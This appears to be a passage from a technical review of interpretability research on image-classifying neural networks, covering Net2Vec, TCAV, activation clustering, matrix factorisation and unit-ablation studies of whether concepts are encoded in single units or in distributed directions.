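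A unit with no single match in another network might still correspond to a small group of units there. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each unit in one network as a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. They added a penalty on the size of the weights (an L1 penalty, or LASSO), which drives most of them to zero or nearly zero. In the second layer, the penalised map used an average of 2.5 units per prediction and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. In the first layer, it used an average of 4.7 units and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty.

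Li and colleagues read a close one-to-one match as a sign of a local code, and a good prediction from a few units as a sign of a "slightly distributed" one. Prediction under a fully distributed code would have needed dense weights. They conclude that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes. Both results count against arbitrary axes, because separately trained networks would not be expected to share a basis, or small groups of units, unless the architecture and training favour some axes over others.

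The conclusion does not extend to the layers where Agrawal and colleagues looked for cats and bicycles. From the third layer on, the map predicted poorly even when it could use every unit. In the fifth, its error was 0.484 without a penalty and 0.477 with a penalty strong enough to remove most of the weights, so the unpenalised map did no better than one that predicted almost nothing. Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. The networks may learn different things in these layers, or the training of the map may have failed.

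### One label, several detectors

Needing several units to read a concept is not quite the same as having a distributed code. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for units that detect object parts, such as wheels, heads and legs, in an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection. They used a version of the PASCAL dataset with boxes around 105 kinds of part.

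They counted each local peak in a unit's activation map as a detection and used a trained regression to adjust its position and shape to fit the part. Because one unit may not cover all the ways a part can look, they also searched for good groups of units with a genetic algorithm, which kept a population of 200 candidate groups and recombined the best ones over 100 generations. A group's detections were all the detections of its members. Even with the regression and the grouping, only 34 of the 105 parts had a detector that they judged good enough, and most of these parts were large or helped a lot in recognising the object.

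A group of this kind responds if any one of its members does, which makes it a union rather than a direction. Suppose one unit detects wheels seen from the side and another detects wheels seen from the front. A read-out for "wheel" needs both, but each can be interpreted alone, and neither has to be involved in encoding any other concept. In that case the label "wheel" is broader than the features the units detect, and the code is still local with respect to those features. Agrawal and colleagues' counts do not distinguish this kind of code from one in which many ambiguous units have to act together. "Cow" may take 100 units because cows appear in many poses and settings.

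Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also showed people the ten images of each object class that activated each unit most, and asked them what the unit responded to. On average, 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of the object and about 10% to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts, but most showed no consistent theme. For each class, about nine units were largely responsible for recognising it, and people could match 40% of those to a part. This suggests that early visual inspections overestimated how common such units are because the units that matter most for a class are also the easiest to interpret.

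### Net2Vec: a weight for every unit

In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi used their Net2Vec method to compare the best unit with the best mixture of units on a much larger set of concepts. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports results for 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels and 1,189 concepts with labels for whole images. They treated outlining a concept (segmentation) and deciding whether an image contains it (classification) as separate tasks.

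For segmentation, they kept Network Dissection's threshold, so a unit counts as active only where its value is among its top 0.5%. Write t_k(x) for the map of unit k on image x after thresholding. Net2Vec gives each of the K units in a layer a weight, adds up the weighted maps and passes the sum at each position through a sigmoid function:

M(x; w) = σ(w₁t₁(x) + w₂t₂(x) + … + w_K t_K(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

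The result is a number between 0 and 1 for each position, and it exceeds one half wherever the weighted sum is positive. Because the weights can be negative, a mixture can subtract one unit's response from another's, which a union cannot do. Suppose one unit fires at strength 1 on both dogs and cats, and another at strength 1 on cats only. With weights of 2 and −3, the sum is 2 on a dog and −1 on a cat, so the mixture outlines only dogs, which neither unit does alone.

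Training adjusts the weights w to make M(x; w) match the labelled pixels. If a concept covers 1% of its images, a read-out that never fires would still be correct on 99% of the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi therefore weighted the loss by the concept's size. Pixels of the concept get weight α and all others get 1 − α, where 1 − α is the average share of the image that the concept covers. For the 1% concept, one concept pixel counts as much as 99 others. Fong and Vedaldi scored the results with intersection over union (IoU), as in Network Dissection.

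Classification works in much the same way, but the read-out averages each unit's map over the whole image and adds a constant to the weighted sum. Half of the training and test images contain the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

To find out how many units it takes to read a concept, they ranked the units by the size of their learned weights, kept the top F, and trained new weights for those alone. Agrawal and colleagues had used the same procedure on far fewer concepts.

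### How often the mixture wins

In segmentation, the learned weights matched or beat the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth. In classification, they did so for about 85–90% of concepts. Some gains were as large as 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy.

Net2Vec says in its main text that a single unit did better than a weighted combination of units for about 10% of concepts, but its figure for conv5 segmentation puts the share at 24%. Fong and Vedaldi attribute most of these failures to small concepts and too few training images. A conv5 map has only 13 by 13 positions, so a concept that fills 1% of an image covers fewer than two of them, which makes the size-weighted loss unstable. For other concepts, there were too few training images and the weights overfitted. In classification, most of the concepts that failed had fewer than 100 training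 images.

If they are right, the 24% are concepts for which the training of the mixture went wrong, not concepts with a perfect unit of their own. The fall from 91.6% to 75.7% would then be weak evidence that deeper layers have a more local code, because the maps also become coarser with depth. In the first layer, the best single unit is also often a very poor detector. One first-layer unit is the best detector for 25 concepts, including "aquarium" with an IoU of 0.25, "sea" with 0.05, "fish" with 0.03 and "wave" with 0.00. It probably responds to blue, so a mixture can easily outline fish better than it does.

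### How many units are enough

As more units were used, segmentation performance levelled off at about 8 units for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Average classification accuracy levelled off at around 40 to 50 units, with a similar point in all the convolutional layers. On these figures, reading a typical part or object takes more than one unit but far fewer than the 256 in conv5.

The threshold may account for much of the figure for colours, which makes them look like the most distributed concepts. It lets each unit mark only a small part of the area an average colour covers. Even if every unit detected the same colour perfectly and no two marked the same pixels, it would take 18 units to cover that area. The same limit affects any concept that fills a lot of the dataset.

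The threshold also discards weak activations. In the network that Agrawal and colleagues studied, about 28% of conv5 values were above zero. They found that replacing all of these with 1 lowered mean average precision on PASCAL only slightly, from 65.6 to 60.8, so it matters more which units are active than how strongly. Net2Vec's segmentation keeps a small fraction of the positive values. If a concept lies partly in many weak activations, the method will miss that part and find fewer units than the concept occupies.

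Individual classes behaved very differently from the averages. Fong and Vedaldi found that scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as they added units. "Bird" and "cow" peaked at a small number of units and then became slightly worse, while "tv monitor" became much worse. "Bottle" and "chair" did best with one unit, though their scores were low throughout, and the images for these concepts came from more than one original collection. The result for "sofa" agrees with the 2014 count, in which both "sofa" and "cow" needed 100 units for 90% of full performance. The result for "cow" differs, since a handful of units gave the best outline here. The number of units needed to read a concept from a layer evidently also depends on whether the read-out has to name the object in a box or outline it, and on how many examples it learns from.

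The fully connected layers show the same dependence. On Broden, Fong and Vedaldi's classification read-outs did worse in fc6 and fc7 than in the convolutional layers just before them. They suggest that the 4,096 units there hold a more distributed code and are harder to optimise over. Agrawal and colleagues had found that fc7 needed the fewest units and gave the best accuracy. But they tested 20 kinds of object, which were close to what the network had learned to classify, while Broden also includes materials, parts and colours, which are less useful to preserve so near the network's output.

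### Units that serve several concepts

Some concepts must share units in conv5, which has only 256 units for 682 concepts, but we learn little from a unit that is the best match for many concepts and a poor match for all of them. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also list the 13 conv5 units that score above 0.15 for at least two concepts on both training and validation images.

Most of these units seem to respond to related things. One responds to horses (0.21), sheep (0.21) and cows (0.20), and appears to detect the torso of a farm animal. Another detects "dotted", "polka-dotted", "honeycombed" and similar patterns. A third responds to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley, which all have round or swirling lines. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such units may detect something coherent that people have no single word for. If so, the code is more local than it seems, and the network's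 categories don't match the labels in Broden. The unit for washing machines and tunnels is harder to explain this way, although both have a round, dark opening.

The gain from mixing units also depends on the training task. It was larger in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, than in networks trained to classify. So a self-supervised network with few single-unit detectors may encode more concepts than Network Dissection's count suggests. By contrast, a GoogLeNet trained on scenes had strong single-unit detectors for scenes, the categories it had to output.

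### Concept vectors and their neighbours

The learned weights for a concept form a vector with one entry per unit, and Fong and Vedaldi used these vectors to compare concepts. When they sorted the conv5 segmentation vectors into 50 clusters, one cluster contained "dog", "cat", "horse", "sheep", "ear", "muzzle", "tail" and "fur". Another contained "person", "arm", "towel" and "apparel". They also did arithmetic with the vectors, as Mikolov and colleagues had done with word vectors. Some of the answers made sense, but they gave examples rather than a success rate over thousands of questions.

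In the same layer of the same network, classification vectors group the concepts differently from segmentation vectors. The segmentation vectors for animals are all close together. The classification vectors put "sheep", "cow" and "horse" in one group, "cat" and "dog" in another, and "bird" near "airplane". Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to context, namely fields, living rooms and sky. A classification vector is trained to predict whether an image contains a sheep, and grass is a good clue, so its direction is partly a direction for grass. A concept can therefore have at least two vectors in a layer, and high accuracy does not show that either of them isolates the concept.

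### What the extra weights explain

A mixture of 256 units has 256 adjustable weights, while picking the best single unit is one choice among 256. A single unit is also one of the possible mixtures, so with enough data and perfect training, the best mixture could never score worse than the best unit on the quantity it was trained for. The share of concepts for which the mixture "matches or beats" the unit would approach 100% even if every concept had a nearly perfect single-unit detector and the other units added only a trace of information. A share of 75.7% or 91.6% is therefore weak evidence on its own that concepts spread over several units.

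*Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) uses only linear read-outs because, when a more complex read-out succeeds, it is hard to tell whether its success comes from the network's representation or from relationships the read-out learned itself. Using linear read-outs reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Accuracy on new images is a partial answer, since weights that merely fit noise would not improve it. The classification results come from validation images, where extra weights can reduce accuracy, as the failures on small sets of examples show. The size of the gains is better evidence than their frequency. An increase of 0.4 in IoU is far too large to come from a trace of extra information, and it means that for some concepts the best unit is a poor guide to what the layer contains. For the other concepts, it would help to know how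 much accuracy each further unit adds, and whether the same number of rotated axes would work as well.

Single units are still informative. From the third convolutional layer on, a unit's score as a lone detector correlates with its learned weight for about 80% of concepts. The mixtures mostly rely on the units that Network Dissection would pick, so its labels are a reasonable first guide even when one unit is not enough. But this correlation cannot show that the unit axes are better than other axes. If the values on a set of axes are roughly uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear read-out gives the most weight to the axes that track the concept best, and this would also hold after a rotation.

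### Readable is not the same as used

A read-out added to the network shows that the activations contain enough information to detect a concept, but the network's own later layers may not use that information. To learn what those layers use, researchers have to measure how the output responds to a change in the activations, for example along a concept vector, as TCAV does.

Linear read-outs can recover this information even from untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained linear read-outs on networks whose weights were still random. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, separate read-outs identified colour perfectly, and shape and texture well above chance. With images of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, read-outs on that layer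 classified each letter correctly more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one of the three properties while the other two were irrelevant. Compared with the untrained network, the relevant property became easier to read, unless the read-out was already perfect. The irrelevant ones became harder to read, but read-out accuracy stayed above chance. A concept can therefore be readable even when the task doesn't require it, because training did not erase it. An untrained copy is a useful baseline for any read-out, because only the improvement over it can be credited to learning.

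A network trained on photographs can also classify images more often by the property that is harder to read from its convolutional layers. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses images in which an object of one class has the texture of another. Read-outs on the convolutional layers of an AlexNet recovered the shape's class for 77.9% of the images and the texture's class for 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. But the network itself named the texture's class for 32.1% of the images and the shape's class for 19.3%. The shape read-outs became less accurate through the fully connected layers, which apparently discard much of the shape information.

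## Directions defined by examples and directions found without labels

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a class score responds when the activations move slightly along a concept's direction. The user defines the concept with a set of example pictures, so the method needs no pixel labels, and the concept need not be one that the network was trained to classify.

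### From example pictures to a direction

To get a direction for "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the side with the striped pictures.

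Suppose a layer has two units, and the striped pictures scatter evenly around (5, 4) while the random pictures scatter in the same way around (1, 1). The best boundary crosses the line between the two centres at its midpoint, at right angles. From the random centre to the striped one, that line runs 4 along the first axis and 3 along the second, so the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). A typical striped picture scores 6.4 along this vector, and a typical random picture scores 1.4.

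Net2Vec gives each unit one weight, but Kim and colleagues give a separate weight to every unit at every position in a convolutional layer. For AlexNet's conv5, with 256 units and 13 by 13 positions, that would be 43,264 weights. With so many weights, only accuracy on held-out pictures is informative. That accuracy was high for colours throughout the network, and it rose in later layers for objects and people.

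### The TCAV score

Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, v for the concept activation vector and h(f(x)) for the score of one class, such as "zebra", before the network converts scores into probabilities. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. It usually differs between images, because the later layers are nonlinear. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Here is the calculation for four imaginary photographs of zebras and v = (0.8, 0.6):

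| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, −2) | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A step of 0.1 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.22 for the first photograph. The second photograph counts just as much toward the TCAV score, although its derivative is one-eleventh as large. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account.

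The TCAV score depends on how the later layers respond to the direction, unlike the accuracy of a read-out. In GoogLeNet and a later relative, Inception V3, the scores linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. They also linked the concept "female" to aprons, a gender stereotype. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to link arms to dumbbells. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, the score for a type of lesion typical of moderate disease was fairly high for the "mild" grade, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate.

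A positive derivative means only that the gradient and the concept vector are less than 90 degrees apart. If a "sheep" vector is partly a direction for grass, as in Net2Vec, a class that responds only to grass can get a high score for sheep. The test also gives little evidence about whether mixtures of units encode concepts better than single units do. In the example, unit 1 alone has derivatives of 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, so it also scores 0.75. Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score, but not with the best single unit.

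### Random concepts and planted captions

A classifier trained to separate two random sets of pictures also yields a vector, and that vector can have an extreme TCAV score. In the last hidden layer, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image. The TCAV score in that layer is therefore 0 or 1 for any direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to the gradient, whatever the direction represents.

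To guard against meaningless concept vectors, Kim and colleagues train each concept's vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. Meaningless vectors should point to either side of the boundary equally often and give an average score of 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore run a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, and discard any concept whose average score does not differ significantly from 0.5. The test removed a high score for "dotted" for zebras in one GoogLeNet layer.

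This test is fairly easy to pass. All 500 runs use the same concept pictures, so any peculiarity of those pictures affects every run. With so many runs, even an average score of 0.52 would pass if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 (t would be about 4.5). In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) instead test the concept's scores against those of random picture sets, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

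The strongest evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could check its results independently. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image. They then trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption, or both. To find out which it used, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions, which would drop if the network had relied on the words.

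For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was always high. For cucumbers, as the captions became less reliable, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose. TCAV therefore tracked a large difference in what the networks used. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for some of the same networks identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the experiment covered only four small-scale networks, and a caption and a picture are far easier to tell apart than "striped" and "zebra-like".

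### Does a concept have only one direction?

A linear classifier returns one vector even if the network does not encode the concept in a single direction. Kim and colleagues support their linear approach by citing earlier work, including Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues, who had disagreed about whether individual units are more meaningful than other directions. Neither study had tested whether a single direction is enough to represent a concept.

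A direction learned from examples can combine features that the network encodes separately. If pictures of wheels from the side lie near (5, 0), pictures of wheels from the front near (0, 5) and other pictures near (0, 0), training a classifier for "wheel" will give a direction close to (0.71, 0.71). This direction separates the wheels from the other pictures well, but no wheel lies along it. A class score that responds only to wheels from the side will still have a positive derivative along this direction, and the user will not learn that the network treats the two views differently.

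Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, looked for such differences by fitting a separate vector to every image, using Net2Vec-style weights to outline the concept in that image alone. They tested six networks, including classifiers and object detectors. The vectors for a concept often formed several groups, rather than the single group expected if the concept had one direction. Vectors for different concepts also overlapped, as those for cars, buses and trucks did in one detector. Training a single vector on as few as 50 to 100 images averaged out the smaller groups.

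These results concern read-outs that outline objects, not TCAV itself. Part of the variation arises because each vector separates an object from its own background, so a car on snow may need different weights from a car on asphalt even if the network encodes both cars identically. Many different vectors may also outline the same object about equally well. Mikriukov and colleagues consider the sensitivity to background useful for finding biases, but it means that separate groups of vectors need not represent separate sub-concepts.

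The choice of example pictures matters for TCAV too. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures had contained suits and ties. Brown and Kvinge found that small, deliberate changes to the example pictures can hide the importance of stripes for zebras or make corgis seem important for honeycombs, and that random noise also lowers the scores. The network stays the same in all these cases, so it may still have a direction for stripes, but a user can easily end up with a different one. The method of computing the vector seems to matter less, since *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual classifier with a faster calculation and gets similar explanations.

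### Clusters of activation vectors

Every method described so far starts from a concept a person has chosen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) instead started from the activations in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. They suspected that a network trained only to classify objects also encodes the parts of those objects in groups of units.

They ran photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time through VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and took the activation vectors at single positions in a layer. They scaled each vector to length 1 and grouped the vectors with k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. To use a cluster as a part detector, they measured how close an image patch's activation vector was to the cluster's centre.

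This amounts to scoring patches along a direction. For an activation vector a of length 1 and a centre μ,

‖a − μ‖² = 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2⟨a, μ⟩,

and since ‖μ‖ is fixed for a given cluster, the nearest patches are those with the largest weighted sum ⟨a, μ⟩. The scaling turned out to be crucial, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the direction of an activation vector carries the visual information and its length does not. For single filters, the same scaling made little difference.

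They then labelled the parts of six kinds of vehicle and compared the best cluster for each part with the best single filter. The table gives the mean average precision for five of the six.

| Vehicle | Labelled parts | Best single filter | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 13 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 12 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 9 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

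The clusters scored higher than the filters, although Wang and colleagues had fewer clusters to choose from (176 against 512 filters for cars). The gain was uneven, and on an older set of labels the best filter scored slightly higher than the best cluster for a car's rear window (0.30 against 0.27). On those labels, the averages for cars were 0.38 for filters, 0.45 for clusters and 0.58 for a linear read-out trained with labels, so clustering closed about a third of the gap between single filters and the read-out.

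In one respect, this is better evidence that parts are spread over several units than Net2Vec's comparison is, because nobody fitted the clusters to the labels. But the clusters came from photographs of a single kind of vehicle, while the filters are shared across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Using randomly chosen patches as centres would have been a useful control. If a random wheel patch detects other wheels nearly as well as a cluster centre does, the result mainly shows that similar patches have similar activation vectors.

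In addition, many clusters matched either several parts or none. Some responded to two to four parts that look alike, such as the front and side windows of a car, and others to background such as sky or railway tracks.

K-means places no limit on the number of centres, so it can return more directions than a layer has dimensions. Wang and colleagues began with one cluster per filter and merged similar ones, which left between 176 and 257 for each kind of vehicle. The six kinds together had 1,328 centres in a space of 512 dimensions. Wang and colleagues did not merge clusters across vehicles, so a car wheel may well have a near-duplicate among the buses, and the total is not evidence that the layer encodes 1,328 concepts. K-means has no sparsity penalty, but it applies a stricter constraint by assigning each activation vector to exactly one cluster, so a patch that is both striped and part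 of a dog gets one centre rather than a sum of two.

### Factorising the activations of one image

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, did describe activation vectors as sums. Their aim was practical. They wanted to show a person what GoogLeNet detects in a picture, and hundreds of channels at every position were too many to display. They therefore used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activation vector at each position p as

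a(p) ≈ s₁(p)d₁ + s₂(p)d₂ + … + s_k(p)d_k.

Each d is a group of units with fixed weights, and each s(p) is the strength of that group at position p. The weights and strengths cannot be negative. With three units and the groups d₁ = (2, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 2), a position with strengths 1 and 2 has the activation vector (2, 3, 4). The middle unit belongs to both groups, so its value alone is not enough to tell which group is present.

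The notebook published with the article, written for the visualisation library Lucid, uses six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat. It estimates each group's effect on a class score by multiplying the group's activations by the gradient. This is similar to TCAV's method, but the notebook keeps the size of the result. Two of the six groups each add about 3.75 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and slightly lower the score for "tiger cat".

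The method looks for far fewer groups than there are units, and so for fewer directions than dimensions, because a person has to be able to take the groups in at a glance. Many strengths may come out as zero because no group can cancel another, but the method has no sparsity penalty, and nothing limits how many groups are active at one position. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say that, in their experience, the constraint against cancelling made the groups more independent and meaningful but reduced accuracy somewhat. They report no measurements of this.

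The groups are also specific to one image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that they would not work well for another, so each group summarises one image's activations and is not evidence of a direction that the network uses across images. The article suggests rotating the axes to separate the concepts in polysemantic units. Researchers later used factorisation to find directions in language models. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found that related features share combinations of units.

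### Clustering pieces of images

TCAV can test only the concepts a user thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this limit with ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts by clustering and then scores them with TCAV. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they cut 50 photographs into segments at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 per photograph). They enlarged the segments to full size, ran them through Inception V3, and sorted the activations into 25 clusters. They kept the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and dropped clusters whose segments came from only a few photographs.

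People found the clusters coherent. When 30 participants were shown six segments, one of which did not belong, they picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labeled in Broden. This coherence does not show that the network has a direction for what the segments share, since the top images of random directions also look coherent.

The TCAV scores provide more evidence about what the network uses. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues checked contained a jersey. When they removed the segments of the five highest-scoring concepts from new photographs, the network misclassified more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. Because they removed pieces of the image rather than directions in the layer, this result confirms that the jerseys matter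 but doesn't show how the network encodes them.

Like Wang and colleagues' method, ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster and has no sparsity penalty. The clustering could produce more centres than dimensions, but Ghorbani and colleagues used at most 25 per class, far fewer than the number of dimensions. They also found apparent duplicates. One class had separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores, and they leave open whether the network represents three kinds of sea or one. We can't tell from the number of clusters, because a setting higher than 25 would have divided the same activations more finely.

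## Removing single units: overall accuracy and single classes

A person may be able to read a concept from a unit that the network barely uses. Researchers use ablation to test how much a network depends on a unit or direction. They fix it to a constant, usually zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, did this to three image classifiers and concluded that the units most selective for a class matter no more than the others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage is concentrated in a few classes, so overall accuracy hides it.

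### Removing units in random order

Morcos and colleagues studied a network with two fully connected hidden layers trained on the MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. To remove a unit, they clamped its value to zero for every image. In convolutional layers, they clamped the unit's whole activation map. On CIFAR-10, clamping each map to its average over the training images did considerably more damage than clamping it to zero, possibly because ReLU units are often at zero anyway.

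They then removed units one after another, in ten different random orders, and plotted accuracy against the number of units removed. They removed units from all layers of the MNIST network, but only from the last three layers of the other two networks. They took a rapid drop in accuracy as a sign that the network relied heavily on individual units.

Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or completely shuffled labels. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so a network can only memorise them. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed. The researchers' explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a unit at random is more likely to destroy something necessary.

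The effect also appeared without shuffled labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal and test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

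These results compare whole networks, so they provide little evidence about how any one network encodes a concept. A network would lose little accuracy from random removals if it spread each class over many units, or if it had spare copies of its class detectors.

Morcos and colleagues define the "single directions" of their title to include weighted combinations of units, but their ablations removed only units. To test random directions, they added increasing amounts of random noise to every unit, scaled to how much that unit normally varies. Memorising networks were again more sensitive, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But this noise disturbs all directions at once, and the comparison is again between networks, so the result doesn't show whether a unit matters more than a random direction in the same network.

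### Selectivity and overall damage

For the question of selective units, Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index from neuroscience. They computed a unit's mean activation for each class, first averaging over all positions if the unit was an activation map. Write μ_max for the highest of these class means and μ_rest for the mean over all other classes. The class selectivity is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

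A unit with a mean activation of 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

The index measures how strongly a unit prefers one class, so an informative unit can still score low. For example, a unit with a mean of 6 on five of the ten digits and 0 on the other five divides the classes perfectly in half, but its selectivity is only 0.38 because μ_rest is 2.67. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's value reveals about the class even when several classes are involved. They got similar results.

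Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the loss (the error that training minimises) rose on test data. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might harm performance, and that methods which interpret networks through such units "may be misleading".

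However, the drop in overall accuracy can understate how much a selective unit matters to its class. A unit with a selectivity of 1 has zero activation on every image outside its class, so clamping it to zero can't change the output for those images. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of equal size, removing such a unit could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then got every image of that class wrong. With ten classes, the limit would be 10 points. An unselective unit is active on many more images, so removing it can change more outputs.

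*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) compared units that respond to only a small fraction of images with units that respond to many. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective ones reduced it significantly. Yet networks that kept both kinds did better, so Kanda and colleagues do not regard the selective units as useless.

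Morcos and colleagues also caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects stripes might respond to zebras, tigers and deckchairs, and so have modest class selectivity, even though the network depends on it to recognize all three. Most of the detectors in Network Dissection detect features rather than classes, since a network trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts has no output for "lamp". Some evidence suggests that feature selectivity behaves differently. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites a study by Ukita in which removing filters selective for line orientation from early layers did more harm than removing unselective ones.

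### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues also found a problem with pooling units from different layers. In the networks Morcos and colleagues studied, selectivity increases with depth, while removing a unit does more damage in early layers than in late ones. Suppose removing two first-layer units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 causes losses of 5 and 6 points, while removing two second-layer units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 causes losses of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit causes the larger loss, but across all four units the more selective ones appear to matter less, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

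Amjad and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 networks for each dataset. They ranked the units by how informative or selective they were and removed them in that order, many at a time. When they ranked all layers together on the digits, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. Those units were mostly in the first layer, whose general features the second layer needs. When they ranked units within a single layer, the informative and selective units were generally the important ones.

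This accounts for part of the disagreement. But Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlations separately for each layer of their convolutional networks and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones, so pooling across layers cannot explain those results. The results might instead reflect differences between the networks. Amjad and colleagues studied no convolutional networks, and the pattern they found was weak in networks trained with batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in all their main convolutional networks.

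### One unit and its worst-hit classes

Zhou and colleagues also removed one unit at a time, but they recorded the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes, and removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero.

One unit in the conv5 layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". These large drops have little effect on overall accuracy because it is the average over 365 classes with equal numbers of test images. The drop for "youth hostel" lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the drop for "bedroom" lowers it by another 0.04. Together they account for about half of the overall drop of 0.2 points, allowing for rounding.

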